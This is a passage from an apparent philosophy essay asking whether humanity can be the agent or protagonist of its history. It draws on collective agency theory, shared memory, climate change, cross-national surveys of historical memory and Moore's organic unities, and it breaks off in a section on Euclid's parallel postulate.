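In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox to the World Health Assembly, where World Health Organization (WHO) member states vote. The assembly adopted the goal the next year, but the campaign remained short of money and staff until the assembly narrowly approved a larger programme in 1966. A small unit in Geneva, led by the American doctor Donald Henderson, planned and coordinated the work. National health services and local staff carried out most of it. Where mass vaccination left gaps, these workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case.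 The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in 1977. An international commission reviewed the evidence, and the assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The WHO kept the archives and published an official history.

The WHO seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It believed that the disease could be wiped out because the virus had no animal host, it aimed at zero cases, and it changed its methods in response to evidence. It also had a procedure for settling close votes. So the campaign probably had a group agent at its centre, and states acted jointly through it.

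It is harder to include everyone else. The People's Republic of China had more than a fifth of the world's people but no seat at the WHO until 1972, and it eliminated smallpox through its own campaign. Schwenkenbecher describes five million people who cut their carbon emissions. They act jointly if each means their cut as a contribution to a common goal and believes that the others are contributing too, but if each acts on a private judgment, the result is only a sum of individual actions. Most people who accepted the smallpox vaccine presumably wanted to protect themselves or their children, which is usually closer to the private case. Some vaccination teams in South Asia used force on people who refused, and those people were certainly not acting jointly with the teams.

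It may be more accurate to say that the WHO and its member states acted on humanity's behalf. One can act on someone's behalf as a lawyer does for clients who have hired them, or as a guardian does for a child who couldn't hire anyone. The WHO was something like a lawyer for its member states, whose delegates had voted for the campaign. It was more like a guardian for humanity as a whole, including the unborn who would never catch smallpox. A guardian can do a child a great deal of good without the child having done anything. On this description, humanity benefited from eradication, but particular people, states and organisations carried it out.

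However, Collins's work suggests a way in which humanity may have been an author too. If thousands of people cross a forest over the years, they may gradually wear a path through it. None of them could have made the path alone, and they never coordinated, but human agency still produced it, unlike a gap that the trees happened to leave. Collins argues that groups of this kind can have abilities without being agents. The result depends on how the members' actions relate to one another, and different members could have produced the same result. The group's ability also explains the result in a more unified way than a long list of individual abilities does.

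All three points apply to smallpox. Vaccination in one country achieved little if travellers kept bringing the virus back from the next. If one donor had withdrawn, another might have replaced it. And people's ability to stop the virus from spreading by acting together explains the outcome better than a list of millions of injections. So "humanity eradicated smallpox" can be true in roughly the way "walkers made this path" is true. In this sense, a history has many authors who together produce its events. But the walkers may never have wanted a path, so this doesn't give the history a single protagonist with a goal.

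The eradication of smallpox differs from the path because some people had the goal for a long time. Jenner predicted in 1801 that vaccination would end the disease. Zhdanov and Henderson took up an aim that Jenner would have recognised, so we can tell the history as one project lasting almost two centuries. Its unity is like the cathedral's. But the people who pursued the aim were a small part of humanity, and no group agent existed throughout.

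### A duty to organise

Perhaps humanity ought to become an agent, even if it isn't one now. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be morally responsible for failing to act. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) discusses a version of her example in which subway passengers watch a bully beat someone. No passenger could safely intervene alone, but two who organised themselves could stop the beating. Held holds that in some such cases the passengers are responsible for not forming an organised group, even if no individual is responsible for not doing what the group would have done. By the same reasoning, people who face a common danger might be at fault for not setting up a way to decide together what to do about it.

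Schmid asks what happens if one subway passenger calls on the others to help and they all look away. The passengers have still failed as a group, even though the one who called on the others belongs to it and did nothing wrong. So the group's responsibility can't mean that every member is partly to blame. Schmid thinks the failure can belong to all of them together if they are jointly aware that the situation calls for them to act. Eye contact may be enough to establish this awareness in a subway car. It is much harder to establish among eight billion people, though people following a pandemic on the news in every country may come fairly close to it.

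Petersson adds that something must link the members of a responsible group to what they failed to do. If someone is trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted, then every pair of people on Earth failed to lift it, but it would be absurd to blame them all. Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly neglected to. This rules out the dead and the unborn in most cases. For example, someone who died in 1400 can't be blamed for not organising against nuclear war. So the humanity that has a duty to organise can only be the people living at a given time, not all generations.

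Schwenkenbecher doubts that even the living have such a duty. People can have a joint duty only if they can act jointly, and the world's population has very limited opportunities to do so. Bill Wringe is more optimistic. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* discusses the "global collective", all the rational agents alive at a given time. Wringe grants that this collective probably isn't an agent on Gilbert's account, or on Peter French's, which requires a corporate decision structure. But it could still be a potential agent. A man with no money in his pocket can be obliged to repay a loan today if he can go to the bank first. Similarly, the world's population might have obligations that it could meet only after organising itself.

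That seems to require humanity to act before it is able to. Wringe answers that individuals do the organising. When people found a company, the company doesn't bring itself into existence. If a group already had to be an agent to become one, no group agent could ever have formed.

Wringe also has to explain whom a global obligation is supposed to guide, since humanity can't listen to a moral argument. Small children at a theatre ought not to make much noise, but we address this demand to their parents, and the parents have a different duty, to keep the children fairly quiet. In Wringe's view, it is likewise individuals who must respond to humanity's obligations. A person can't end world poverty but may be obliged to help build institutions that could.

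Collins rejects this result, arguing that obligations exist to guide decisions, so a group that can't make decisions has none. Collins concludes that humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so. In *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'*, Wringe (2020) replies to the related objection from inability, arguing that it relies on a version of "ought implies can" that isn't suited to things people do only together. That reply mostly doesn't answer Collins's point about decisions. The theatre example doesn't help much either, because a child can usually keep quiet when a parent asks, whereas humanity can respond to its members only through what those members do.

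Held and Wringe hold that the responsibility already exists and that people ought to create the organised group. If they are right, humanity has a task at which it could succeed or fail, which sounds like the beginning of a plot. But a task that someone ought to take on is not yet one of their goals. For example, a prince who has a duty to free his country but never thinks about doing so isn't on a quest to free it.

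### Virtues and vices on the largest scale

Toby Ord goes further than either of them in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he looks at humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time" and asks what its virtues and vices are. Unlike Wringe's global collective, this agent includes the dead and the unborn. In a 2019 talk, Ord says that humanity shows a staggering lack of patience, prudence and wisdom by risking its whole future.

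Ord admits that humanity "is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and compete constantly. He replies that this is true of all collective agents, and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company has a way to make common decisions even when its members disagree. Its directors may loathe one another, yet once they have voted, the company has a policy. Humanity has no comparable way to decide, and would still lack one if all eight billion people agreed about everything.

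In *The Precipice*, Ord says that we could give civilisational virtues fundamental moral significance or treat them simply as a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies, so he doesn't insist that humanity literally has a character. The second option makes humanity's agency a useful fiction. For example, Ord's comparison of humanity with an adolescent draws attention to the habit of taking quick benefits and ignoring slow harms.

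Treating humanity as a single agent can also suggest the wrong remedy. Unlike a reckless adolescent, who often risks his own future, a reckless generation risks mainly other people's. And what looks like impatience in humanity may come from rivalry between patient states. Each might be willing to give up a dangerous weapon if it could be sure the others would too. They would need a treaty with inspections, not more patience.

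Sandberg tries to show that the virtues could be real. A group can have a virtue because most of its members have it, but Sandberg is more interested in virtues that belong to the group as such. Philosophers disagree about what these require. On Donald Beggs's account, a group can have a virtue if it stably behaves in the right way, even if no member deserves the credit. Miranda Fricker also requires the members to commit themselves to a good end because it is good. A market that makes everyone richer while each trader seeks only profit would be virtuous on Beggs's account but not on Fricker's. Humanity could easily have virtues and vices in Beggs's sense, since these are facts about how a group tends to behave. But having them would not make humanity an agent, just as it does not make the market one.

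Efforts to protect the environment come closer to what Fricker has in mind. Scientists noticed risks, activists and intellectuals brought them into public debate, and governments and international organisations responded with laws and treaties. Sandberg describes this as a pooled understanding that leads to institutions, which then guide later action. In this case, something like humanity's beliefs affects what humanity does.

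Sandberg also considers the objection that large-scale history follows its own laws, as the pressure of a gas follows simple laws whatever its individual molecules do. Humanity would then have no more choice than the gas. Drawing on Karl Popper, Sandberg replies that new ideas are unpredictable and that small events can change the whole system. For example, people at one meeting in 1944 set up the Bretton Woods system, which shaped the world economy for decades. This is a good reply to the claim that individual choices don't matter, but it doesn't show that humanity made a choice, because most of the world's people had no say in who went to Bretton Woods.

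Sandberg cautiously concludes that humanity is not yet a fully autonomous agent. An autonomous agent controls what it does through rational reflection. Humanity has institutions that reflect, but in a world of largely independent states they have too little control over what humanity does. Partial exceptions include the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Sandberg thinks that humanity might eventually become fully autonomous, possibly with AI systems helping to coordinate it. Agency therefore comes in degrees and can vary by issue, so humanity may already be something like an agent in protecting the ozone layer but not at all like one in matters of war.

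### If humanity became an agent late in its history

Suppose that in the year 3000 people set up a world assembly that everyone accepts, with a consistent way of making decisions and a good archive. It might resolve that the famines of the past should not have been for nothing, and plan accordingly. The assembly could then be the first to care about human history as a whole on humanity's behalf, if making and acting on such resolutions counts as caring. Velleman may well require more, since his principle concerns what a subject can care about, and it is unclear whether a group without feelings of its own can care about anything.

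How humanity became a single agent would matter too. The easiest way to give humanity consistent judgments is a dictatorship, as the theorem implies. A dictator whom everyone obeyed could give the world a single set of beliefs and goals and carry out plans lasting decades. But the resulting history would seem to be the dictator's story, in which everyone else served only to carry out the dictator's plans. If humanity is to be the protagonist, its decisions must also respond to what its members think, and List and Pettit show that this demand is in tension with consistency.

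Even a fair assembly would have existed for only a fraction of human history. A defender could compare the earlier centuries to infancy, which is part of a person's life story. But a baby and the adult it becomes are the same living human being, whereas the childhoods of a company's founders are not part of the company's own past. The people who lived through the second-century famine had never heard of the assembly and had agreed to nothing on its behalf. For the famine to be part of the assembly's own past, something other than agency would have to connect the assembly with those people, such as common descent or stories passed down through the generations.

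## The view that shared memory and storytelling can make humanity a "we"

Americans sometimes say "we declared independence in 1776", although none of them was there and many have no ancestor who was. They speak as members of a community whose past they treat as their own, and hardly anyone finds this odd. If people could say "we" in the same way about the whole human past, the famine of the second century could belong to the citizens of the year 3000, even though no group agent had existed in between.

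### People who say "we"

The philosopher David Carr worked out this idea in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986). He starts from things that people do together. When a group builds a house, each member does only part of the work, so none can truthfully say "I built a house", but they can say "we built a house". To carry out a long project like this, the members have to see the foundations, walls and roof as stages of one undertaking with a beginning and an end, much as a storyteller would. A person is at once the narrator, audience and main character of their own life, but in a group different people can take these roles. One or a few members say what "we" have been through and where "we" are heading, the rest accept the account, and all of them act it out.

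For Carr, a community exists where people accept such a story about a "we" that lasts through its experiences and actions. The story helps create the group it describes. For example, people who all earn low wages may be only a statistical category. They become a community when they start to see their low pay as something happening to "us" and respond to it together.

This is a modest claim about what groups are. In *On being historical*, Carr (2021) holds that a "we" exists just as long as its members say and think "we". In a 2026 interview with Filip Gołaszewski, *The Temporality of the Life-Story*, he adds that they must also act in its name, and that a community can fall apart for lack of support and so face its own death, as a person does. Carr is describing how people experience social life, and he does not claim that groups have minds of their own. Such a community does not need the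 consistent judgments and decision procedures that List and Pettit require of an agent.

A community can also reach back beyond the lifetimes of its members. Carr knew a great-grandmother, born during the American Civil War, who had known grandparents born in the eighteenth century. Only one person separates Carr from people who lived more than two hundred years ago. In Carr's view, a member of a community takes part in a subject that began before they were born and may continue after they die.

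Carr's example of a "we" as large as humanity is the sentence "We landed on the moon in 1969", spoken by someone who has never left the Earth. Carr suggests that this person may be speaking for the human race. The plaque the astronauts left, which reads "came in peace for all mankind", supports that reading. But they also planted an American flag, and someone in Moscow who said "they landed on the moon" would not have been wrong. A person who says "we" may feel part of humanity only for an evening of watching television, whereas Carr requires an experience or action that endures.

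Carr also doubts whether his account of how the past matters to people fits every society. He traces the interest in history for its own sake to nineteenth-century Europe and its religious background. In many ancient societies, people turned to the past for other reasons, such as justifying a ruler, performing a ritual or finding models of good conduct. So a single story of the human past might satisfy a wish that many people in history never had.

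### Stories that keep a project going

Carr's claim is about what makes a community. Shaun Gallagher and Deborah Tollefsen apply a similar idea to the more practical question of why people stay in a joint project when they have reasons to leave. In *The narrative sense of others*, Gallagher (2017) remarks that philosophers often use narrative to explain how one person acts but very rarely to explain how people act together.

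The problem arises because people can share an intention for different reasons. Of two masons who intend to build the cathedral together, one may want the wages and the other may hope for salvation. If the next town offers better pay, the first has a good reason to go, and the longer the work takes, the more such offers there will be. Tollefsen and Gallagher (2017), in *We-Narratives and the Stability and Depth of Shared Agency*, suggest that the stories people tell about their joint projects help create a stable and deep "we". If the mason thinks "we have been building this since my grandfather's day", he can see that leaving would mean abandoning something he is part of. In *Advancing the 'We' Through Narrative* (2019), Gallagher and Tollefsen add that people typically attribute joint agency in the form of such "we-narratives", which contribute to a group's identity as well as its stability.

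Stories have an advantage over joint commitments when a project outlasts its members, because a story only needs living people to take it up. A vaccinator in Somalia in 1977 who knew of Jenner's prediction could see herself as finishing what he began, and his hopes could be among her reasons to keep working.

However, we-narratives stabilise projects that people have already started, and humanity as a whole hasn't started one. Such narratives also work as well for groups that divide humanity. A feud can last for generations because each clan teaches its children what "they" did to "us". The more firmly these stories hold each clan together, the harder it may be for both clans to accept a story in which they are one people.

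### Common memory and shared memory

A story can hold a group together only if the group has some way of remembering it. The philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes two possible meanings of a group's memory. In December 1989, a crowd in Bucharest booed the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, starting the uprising that brought him down. In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit (2002) imagines that the secret police had restored Ceaușescu to power. Everyone who had been in the square or watched on television would have remembered the booing, but nobody would have dared to mention it.

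The booing would then have been a common memory, which is the sum of what individuals remember. A society has a common memory of an event if enough of its members remember it, and Margalit mentions 70 per cent as one possible threshold. The booing would not have been a shared memory, because shared memory requires communication. People who stood in different corners of the square each saw only a fragment. To form a shared memory, they have to fit their fragments together into one version, which people who weren't there can then learn from them.

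Shared memory depends on a division of labour. In a traditional society, people may get it directly from a priest or a storyteller, while modern societies also use archives, monuments and street names. Margalit met a young man in Prague who knew vaguely that something terrible had happened in the village of Lidice during some war. (The Nazis massacred its men after the Czech underground assassinated Reinhard Heydrich, the Nazi governor in Prague.) The young man still shares in the memory, because he belongs to a network of people and institutions that can fill in what he doesn't know. He is less likely to belong to a network that can tell him about the massacre at Oradour-sur-Glane in France. In Margalit's view, every member of a community of memory is responsible for seeing that the memory survives, but each needs to remember only a little.

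It follows that humanity could have a shared memory even if most people knew very little history. It wouldn't need a single mind either, since a network is enough. Margalit thinks "collective will", by contrast, is a deceptive metaphor, because a society has no centre that corresponds to a self, and a dictator may offer to be that centre.

The network can also extend through time, with each generation remembering what the previous one passed on. But while a person can only really remember something that happened, a chain of shared memory may lead back to a story instead of an event. Margalit's example is the Jewish memory of the Exodus from Egypt, which exists whether or not the Exodus took place. Communities often protect such a memory by welcoming other evidence only where it agrees with the tradition.

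Shared memories can be false, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants them to give human history narrative value. Suppose some ninth-century engineers believe that their design goes back to the survivors of an earlier famine, but a builder invented it the year before and attached an old legend to it. The engineers and the survivors would belong to the same remembered story, yet nothing the survivors did would have helped anyone eat. The shared memory might create a "we", but only a real contribution from the survivors could redeem the famine. Humanity would therefore need critical historians as well as storytellers, and the historians might show that some of the best stories are false.

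### Why Margalit doubts that humanity can remember together

Margalit states as a fact that humanity "is not a community of memory", although he allows that it may become one. He bases this on a distinction between thick and thin relations. Thick relations connect us with family, friends, lovers and compatriots, and depend on a shared past. Thin relations connect us with strangers just because they are human. We owe respect to everyone, but we owe loyalty and care to those we have thick relations with. Families, religious communities and nations are natural communities of memory because thick relations already hold them together.

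Some of the dead have no such community to remember them. In 1929, Stalin ordered the liquidation of the kulaks, a class of better-off peasants. The tsarist government had deliberately created this class by giving peasants medium-sized farms, and its members shared economic interests but had no common memory. Margalit asks why, if anybody is to remember them as kulaks, it shouldn't be humanity.

One possible objection to a human community of memory is that it makes no sense to care about everyone. Perhaps friends are friends only by contrast with foes, and humanity has nobody outside it. Margalit replies that even if caring needs a contrast, a possible one is enough. We could care about all human beings while merely imagining someone we didn't care about, just as Genesis can speak of darkness before the creation of light. So a human community of memory is at least conceivable.

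Margalit's other doubts are practical. The institutions storing humanity's memories would likely be bureaucratic and soulless. People also remember an event much better when it belongs to a connected history. The massacre at My Lai means little to someone who knows nothing else about the Vietnam War, and a collection of atrocities from every continent would consist largely of such isolated events. Some events would also get more attention than others for bad reasons. Margalit points out that his readers remember Kosovo better than Rwanda, although far more people died in Rwanda. Atrocities in rich countries would seem morally more important because people remembered them better.

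Despite these doubts, Margalit thinks humanity ought to remember crimes such as enslavement and mass extermination, because they attack the idea of a shared humanity, on which morality rests, and because those who commit them often try to control what people later remember. Remembering human triumphs would be good too, but he thinks that protecting morality is a must, while promoting it is only highly desirable.

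If humanity only fulfilled this duty, it would have a set of warnings but not yet a story. A warning becomes part of a plot when somebody acts on it. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", had studied the massacres of the Armenians, and his campaign led to the United Nations convention against genocide in 1948. The memory of a crime helped produce a law, and believers in narrative value look for this kind of connection. Lemkin was able to make it even though humanity had not yet become a community of memory.

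### A unity that comes from danger

Climate change may seem to give everyone a reason to say "we". In his 2009 essay *The climate of history*, republished by Eurozine, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argues that historians can't understand the crisis if they think only about capitalism and empires. Human beings have together become a geological force, and warming threatens conditions that all human societies depend on. Farming, for instance, began when the climate settled into a range in which grasses such as wheat and barley could grow, and every political system depends on that range. To understand this, we have to think of human beings as one species among others.

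The biologist Edward O. Wilson hoped that people would achieve "self-understanding as a unified species". Chakrabarty is sceptical, because we "never experience ourselves as a species". We can only infer that the species exists, since nobody can experience being a concept. A farmer can experience a failed harvest, and a family can experience a fire at the edge of their suburb, but they can't experience humanity altering the atmosphere, which only scientific analysis can reveal.

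If Chakrabarty's point is right, it is a problem for Carr, whose "we" comes from the experience of belonging. But nobody experiences a whole nation either, since citizens meet only a tiny fraction of their compatriots. They experience voting, queuing for rations or hearing of a victory *as* members of the nation. Someone who watched the moon landing could likewise experience it as one of "us" without any idea of what it is like to be a specimen of *Homo sapiens*. So the point seems right about the biological species but weaker against humanity understood as all generations. Still, people have very few occasions to do or suffer anything as members of humanity.

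Chakrabarty thinks that shared danger may make humanity a "we". Climate change raises the question of a human "us", which he describes as a universal that arises from a shared sense of catastrophe. He provisionally calls this universal a "negative universal history". It would support a global politics without the myth that everyone has the same identity, so people could keep their differences and still recognise that they face the same danger.

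Carr also observes that wars and other crises help to make a "we" real. After the breach of the Berlin Wall in 1989 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the sense of community was probably strongest among Germans and Americans respectively, but people far beyond those countries felt it too. Psychologists call a vivid memory of where one was on hearing such news a flashbulb memory. Margalit speculates that people keep these details because the details connect them personally with a shared event. Many people around the world kept such a memory of John F. Kennedy's assassination for years. Even within one country, though, a shock can affect groups differently. White Americans have better flashbulb memories of Kennedy's death, and black Americans have better ones of Martin Luther King's.

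A danger could also supply the contrast that caring may need, since people can contrast humanity with a virus or a rising sea without making any group the enemy. But such dangers don't threaten everyone equally. In 2020 people in almost every country feared the same new coronavirus, yet when vaccines arrived, rich states bought most of the early doses. Critics on the left similarly argue that talk of "the species" in discussions of climate change hides the fact that rich countries and classes did most of the damage. Chakrabarty accepts that rich countries bear a special responsibility, but replies that the history of capitalism doesn't explain why a warmer planet is a crisis for human life.

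More basically, danger unites only the people who face it. The living and the unborn have a stake in the future climate, but a weaver who died in 1350 does not. A "we" based on danger alone would share a future task but very little past, so the weaver's hardships would not be part of its story.

### What surveys show

Surveys can test some of this. If humanity were a "we" in Carr's sense, people in different countries would pick out many of the same events, connect them in roughly the same way, and think of the people involved as "us".

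The evidence is best for the first of these. In 2005, the psychologist James Liu and colleagues published a study that used open-ended questions to ask students in six Asian and six Western samples for the most important events in world history and the most influential people of the last thousand years. The lists were surprisingly similar. Recent wars and politics dominated them, above all the world wars and Hitler, while science and economics hardly featured. The students' choices of events leaned more towards Europe than towards their own countries. This may show that people everywhere share a memory, or only that European and American accounts have spread further than others.

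A later study by Liu and colleagues (2012) suggests that the agreement is limited. They had 5,800 students in 30 societies rate 40 historical events from negative to positive, then looked at which events people grouped together. No single pattern fitted all 30 societies well. The students agreed much more about what counted as a calamity than about what counted as progress. That fits the ideas of Margalit and Chakrabarty, who both expect humanity to find unity in its disasters. A shared story of human improvement would be harder to tell, since people would first have to agree on what has improved.

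Roediger and Jäggi, in *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World*, recount how they and their colleagues used Liu's survey to ask about national pride. Near the end, they added a question asking students what contribution, from 0 to 100 per cent, their country had made to world history. Zaromb and colleagues (2018), in *We Made History*, report the answers of 6,185 students in 35 countries. The average was 11 per cent in Switzerland, 30 in the United States, 39 in Malaysia and 61 in Russia. The 35 averages add up to 1,156 per cent, or about 33 per country. If the countries' shares can't total more than 100 per cent, the average share must be below 3 per cent.

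These numbers may exaggerate national vanity. The blog post *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* relates the result to how people estimate proportions. People tend to overestimate any small share. Researchers could separate this habit from pride by asking Malaysians about Peru as well as Malaysia. Contributions also may not have to add up to 100 percent. If two people carry a piano upstairs and neither could have managed alone, each can fairly claim more than half the credit. But neither point easily explains why Malaysians gave their country more than three times as much credit as the Swiss gave theirs.

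A similar study of American states shows that overclaiming is poor evidence about whether a "we" exists. Putnam, Ross and colleagues, in *Collective Narcissism*, asked 2,898 Americans what percentage of their country's history their home state had contributed. The averages ranged from 9 per cent in Iowa to 41 in Virginia. Even if every state had averaged only 9 per cent, the total would have been 450. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State's Role in Building the Nation*, the researchers had told people that there were 50 states and that the total should be 100. Yet Americans are a standard example of people who say "we" about a common past. Virginians can exaggerate their part in the American story because they accept that there is an American story. By the same reasoning, nations that exaggerate their part in world history may still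 belong to a human "we".

Disagreement about the plot is more damaging. PsyPost's *Study finds people overestimate their own country's contribution to World War II* describes a survey in eleven countries. In the article, the psychologist Henry Roediger says that Russians and Americans had profoundly different views about the war's major events and who won it. People in the other nine countries, including China, generally shared the American view. A Russian and an American might both list the Battle of Stalingrad and the Normandy landings, but if one thinks the war turned at Stalingrad and the other thinks it turned in Normandy, their stories have different heroes. The world therefore lacks a common story about the event most prominent in its memory.

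Other researchers have measured the feeling of belonging directly. *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (2012), by Sam McFarland and colleagues, presented a scale of nine questions, which Americans answered separately about their community, Americans and people all over the world. One question was how often they used the word "we" for each group, which is close to the question Carr's account suggests. People who identified more strongly with all humanity cared more about human rights abroad and valued American and Afghan lives more equally. Such people may not be rare, since 51 per cent of respondents in a 2016 GlobeScan poll of 18 countries for the BBC World Service said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country.

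These results measure individuals' attitudes, so at most they establish something like Margalit's common memory. A billion people could each feel close to humanity without sharing any account of what humanity has been through, just as the Romanians in Margalit's example could each remember the booing without ever speaking of it. McFarland's questions are also about people all over the world, which respondents will naturally take to mean living people, so someone could score very highly without ever thinking of a Bronze Age potter as one of "us".

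### Who has to accept the story?

Even in close communities, few people tell the group's story. Suppose thirty of the thousand people in a valley keep a chronicle that begins "We came here to escape the salt tax". The other 970 might know only roughly what it contains, but consult it about boundaries and festivals and complain when it is wrong. Or they might never have heard of it. Or they might all have heard of it, but half of them reject it because their own ancestors came to collect the tax.

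When the same thirty people always tell a valley's story, it is the valley's understanding of itself only if the others rely on it and can correct it. Common memory may require some percentage of the population to remember, but a shared story requires this relation between those who tell it and those who don't. A small minority's account could therefore in principle count as humanity's self-interpretation. This fits Carr's condition that the other members accept the account, and Margalit's division of labour.

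After the Second World War, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, tried to provide humanity with such a chronicle. It set up an international commission to write a *History of Mankind*, and the first volume appeared in 1963. The contributors couldn't agree on a single account, so the editors printed the objections of Soviet scholars in the notes. Most of the world has never heard of the work, just as the valley has never heard of its chronicle. Few people have read it, and fewer would turn to it to find out who "we" are.

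Those who speak for humanity may also lack the standing to do so. One proposal for the Holocaust memorial in Berlin was to inscribe it with the commandment against killing, in Hebrew, as a message from humanity to humanity. Margalit thinks this would have been a mistake. He argues that the Germans, as a community connected with the perpetrators, can't step outside that role and speak for everyone. He also thinks it is wrong to remember the victims merely as human beings, since many of them would have called themselves Jews. A similar problem arises when someone sums up an empire's history by saying that "we" have often been cruel to one another. The descendants of the conquered may reasonably answer that they weren't the ones being cruel.

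However, a human "we" may not need a single agreed story. *Narratives and the Member's Perspective* (2025) discusses the view that a common narrative makes people a group, so that the group's existence depends on the narrative's coherence. Its subtitle points towards an "inter-narrative" approach instead. For example, a brother and sister may disagree about why their parents divorced, but each knows the other's version, takes it to be about the same family and feels obliged to answer it. That is enough for them to have a shared past. Russians and Americans who argue about who won the war are in a similar position, as were the Soviet scholars in UNESCO's notes. If humanity is a "we" today, this is probably the most plausible sense in which it is one.

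People can only have such arguments if they know of one another. In the year 1000, a farmer in Peru and a farmer in Japan had no stories about each other to dispute. They can enter a human "we" only if later people adopt them as predecessors, as an immigrant who becomes an American may adopt the founders of the United States. These later people can care how the whole history goes, so they have a point of view that Velleman's cow lacks. But only some living people have that point of view until the rest come to share it, and the two farmers can never accept or reject their part in the story.

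## The view that a history can have narrative value without a protagonist

A farmer in Peru who had never heard of Japan could not accept a part in the human story. That may not matter if narrative value lies in how events fit together. A history could then be better because of its pattern, even if nobody in it saw the pattern and humanity has no point of view of its own.

### Wholes and their parts

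This view rests on a principle from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, in which Moore (1903) argues that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He calls a whole organic if the two differ. His example is awareness of a beautiful object. He thinks this awareness is very good, even though the object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness by itself often has little value, as when people are aware of dull things. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives the simpler example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a whole painting more beautiful.

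We can apply this to the two histories that each came to 55. Suppose the link between the second-century famine and the ninth-century granaries adds 3. The history with the link is then worth 58, and the one in which good weather fed everybody is still worth 55, although welfare in each century is the same in both. Moore holds that a part keeps the same value inside a whole as outside it, so the famine remains as bad as if nobody had learned from it. Masny objects that later learning can't cancel what earlier people suffered. On Moore's account it doesn't have to, because the extra 3 belongs to the history and not to the famine.

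However, Moore's principle allows for such a bonus without showing that there is one, and one of his own examples suggests a difficulty. As Heathwood explains, Moore thought that a wrongdoer's wickedness and later suffering under punishment can form a whole that is less bad than the wickedness alone. But the wrongdoer must be the one who suffers, since punishing a stranger would just add a second evil. Redemption may also require a single subject. If learning makes up for hardship only when the subject who learns is the one who suffered the hardship, the granary history has no such bonus.

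Some philosophers are also skeptical of organic wholes in general. Heathwood reports the reply that upward trends and variety usually have good effects, which may be enough to explain why people like them. A life without variety, for instance, is boring. This reply is weaker here because the welfare figures already include any good effects, though our intuitions may not fully reflect that. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle of organic unities itself and discusses Moore's method of isolation, in which we consider how good a thing would be if it existed quite alone. Few people have a clear idea of how good ten centuries of history would be in isolation.

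In *Leading Lives*, Brännmark (2003) would understand a life through its narrative structure. Philosophers usually explain a good life with a short list of things that make people happy wherever they occur in it. Some also add organic wholes, or add meaning to the list, but Brännmark thinks organic wholes are too small a change and would give up the list. The National Humanities Center essay describes two kinds of meaning that he thinks affect how good a life is. An event has contrastive meaning because of its relation to other events, and purposive meaning arises when the point of one activity gives a point to others.

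Neither kind obviously needs a single subject. A modest harvest has a different meaning after a famine than after years of plenty, even if the people who eat it are the grandchildren of those who starved. Copying out a table of star positions is drudgery, but it has a point if an astronomer will use the table, even centuries later. But Brännmark is writing about lives, each of which somebody leads, so applying the idea to humanity goes beyond his claim. The National Humanities Center essay also objects that we have no satisfactory account of how a life's meaningfulness differs from how well it goes for the person. A defender of the human story can avoid this problem by claiming only impersonal value.

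### The slate quarry

The history of a place sometimes seems to matter even though the place has no mind. *The Integrity of Nature Over Time* (Holland and O'Neill 1996) describes a disused slate quarry in North Wales. Most people would have called it an eyesore, and little lived there apart from a few colonising species, so the local council decided to landscape it. When work started, local people objected. The project would have buried the slate stairways, the caverns and the exposed rock face, which recorded the community's long engagement with the mountain. Higher up, the last quarrymen's coats and boots were still rotting in the workmen's huts.

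If the council had valued each item separately, landscaping would have looked easy to justify, because rotting boots are worth nothing, the huts are worth very little, and grass is prettier than rubble. Holland and O'Neill reject this method. They think we should ask "what would make the most appropriate trajectory from what has gone before?" They offer no formula, because they think the answer takes judgement from people who know the place well, but they suggest that there can be too much change or too little. Burying the quarry looks like too much. Putting the boots in a glass case might be too little, since it would turn a changing place into a museum piece, and Holland and O'Neill are inclined to leave some of the boots to rot. The past therefore limits what would be fitting to do next, even though the mountain and the quarry have no memories or desires.

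A history also makes a place hard to replace. An exact copy of the quarry, with new boots aged to match, would not be what the local people wanted to keep. Holland and O'Neill make the same point with pandas. If people froze naturally conceived panda embryos and released the grown animals into a bamboo plantation 500 years later, the pandas would have a natural origin, but their later history would make it hard to call them natural. Holland and O'Neill use "nature" as the name of a particular thing with a particular past. Someone could use "humanity" in the same way. Beings on another planet might have the same welfare in the same order as we do, but they couldn't continue our history.

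Holland and O'Neill retold these walks in *Environmental Values* (2008), written with Andrew Light. *Place-Historical Narratives* (Palmer 2011), a response to the book, accepts much of their account of why places matter, but argues that the meaning of a place is its meaning to people. On this reading, a commitment to the quarry is really a commitment to the community that remembers the miners. The quarry would then show only that a story with an audience can be valuable without a protagonist. If human history is like that, its narrative value depends on there being people who care about it. Holland and O'Neill seem to claim more than this, because they say that the history of the natural world matters just as much as human history.

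Palmer also thinks that stories about places leave out too much. The boots commemorate the miners but not the women who washed their filthy clothes, often while pregnant. Palmer's main case is Milden, a Suffolk village on a possible route for a high-voltage power line. The pylons would tower over an ancient landscape and seem to have no place in its story. But life in Milden already depends on electricity from elsewhere, and the emissions from producing it affect people far away. A fuller story of the village would have to include these links.

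Palmer's criticism suggests a way to get from histories of places to a history of humanity. The Welsh quarries, for example, sent slate to Hamburg when the city rebuilt after the fire of 1842. Anyone who followed all the links into and out of one quarry would soon be telling a large part of human history, without supposing that a single mind unified it.

### A problem handed down for two thousand years

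Trade links places, but the history of a mathematical problem has more of a plot. Around 300 BC, Euclid based his geometry on five postulates. The fifth amounts to the claim that, for any line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point is parallel to the original line. This seemed less obvious than the other four, so mathematicians tried to prove it from them. Omar Khayyam tried in eleventh-century Persia, and many others tried after him.

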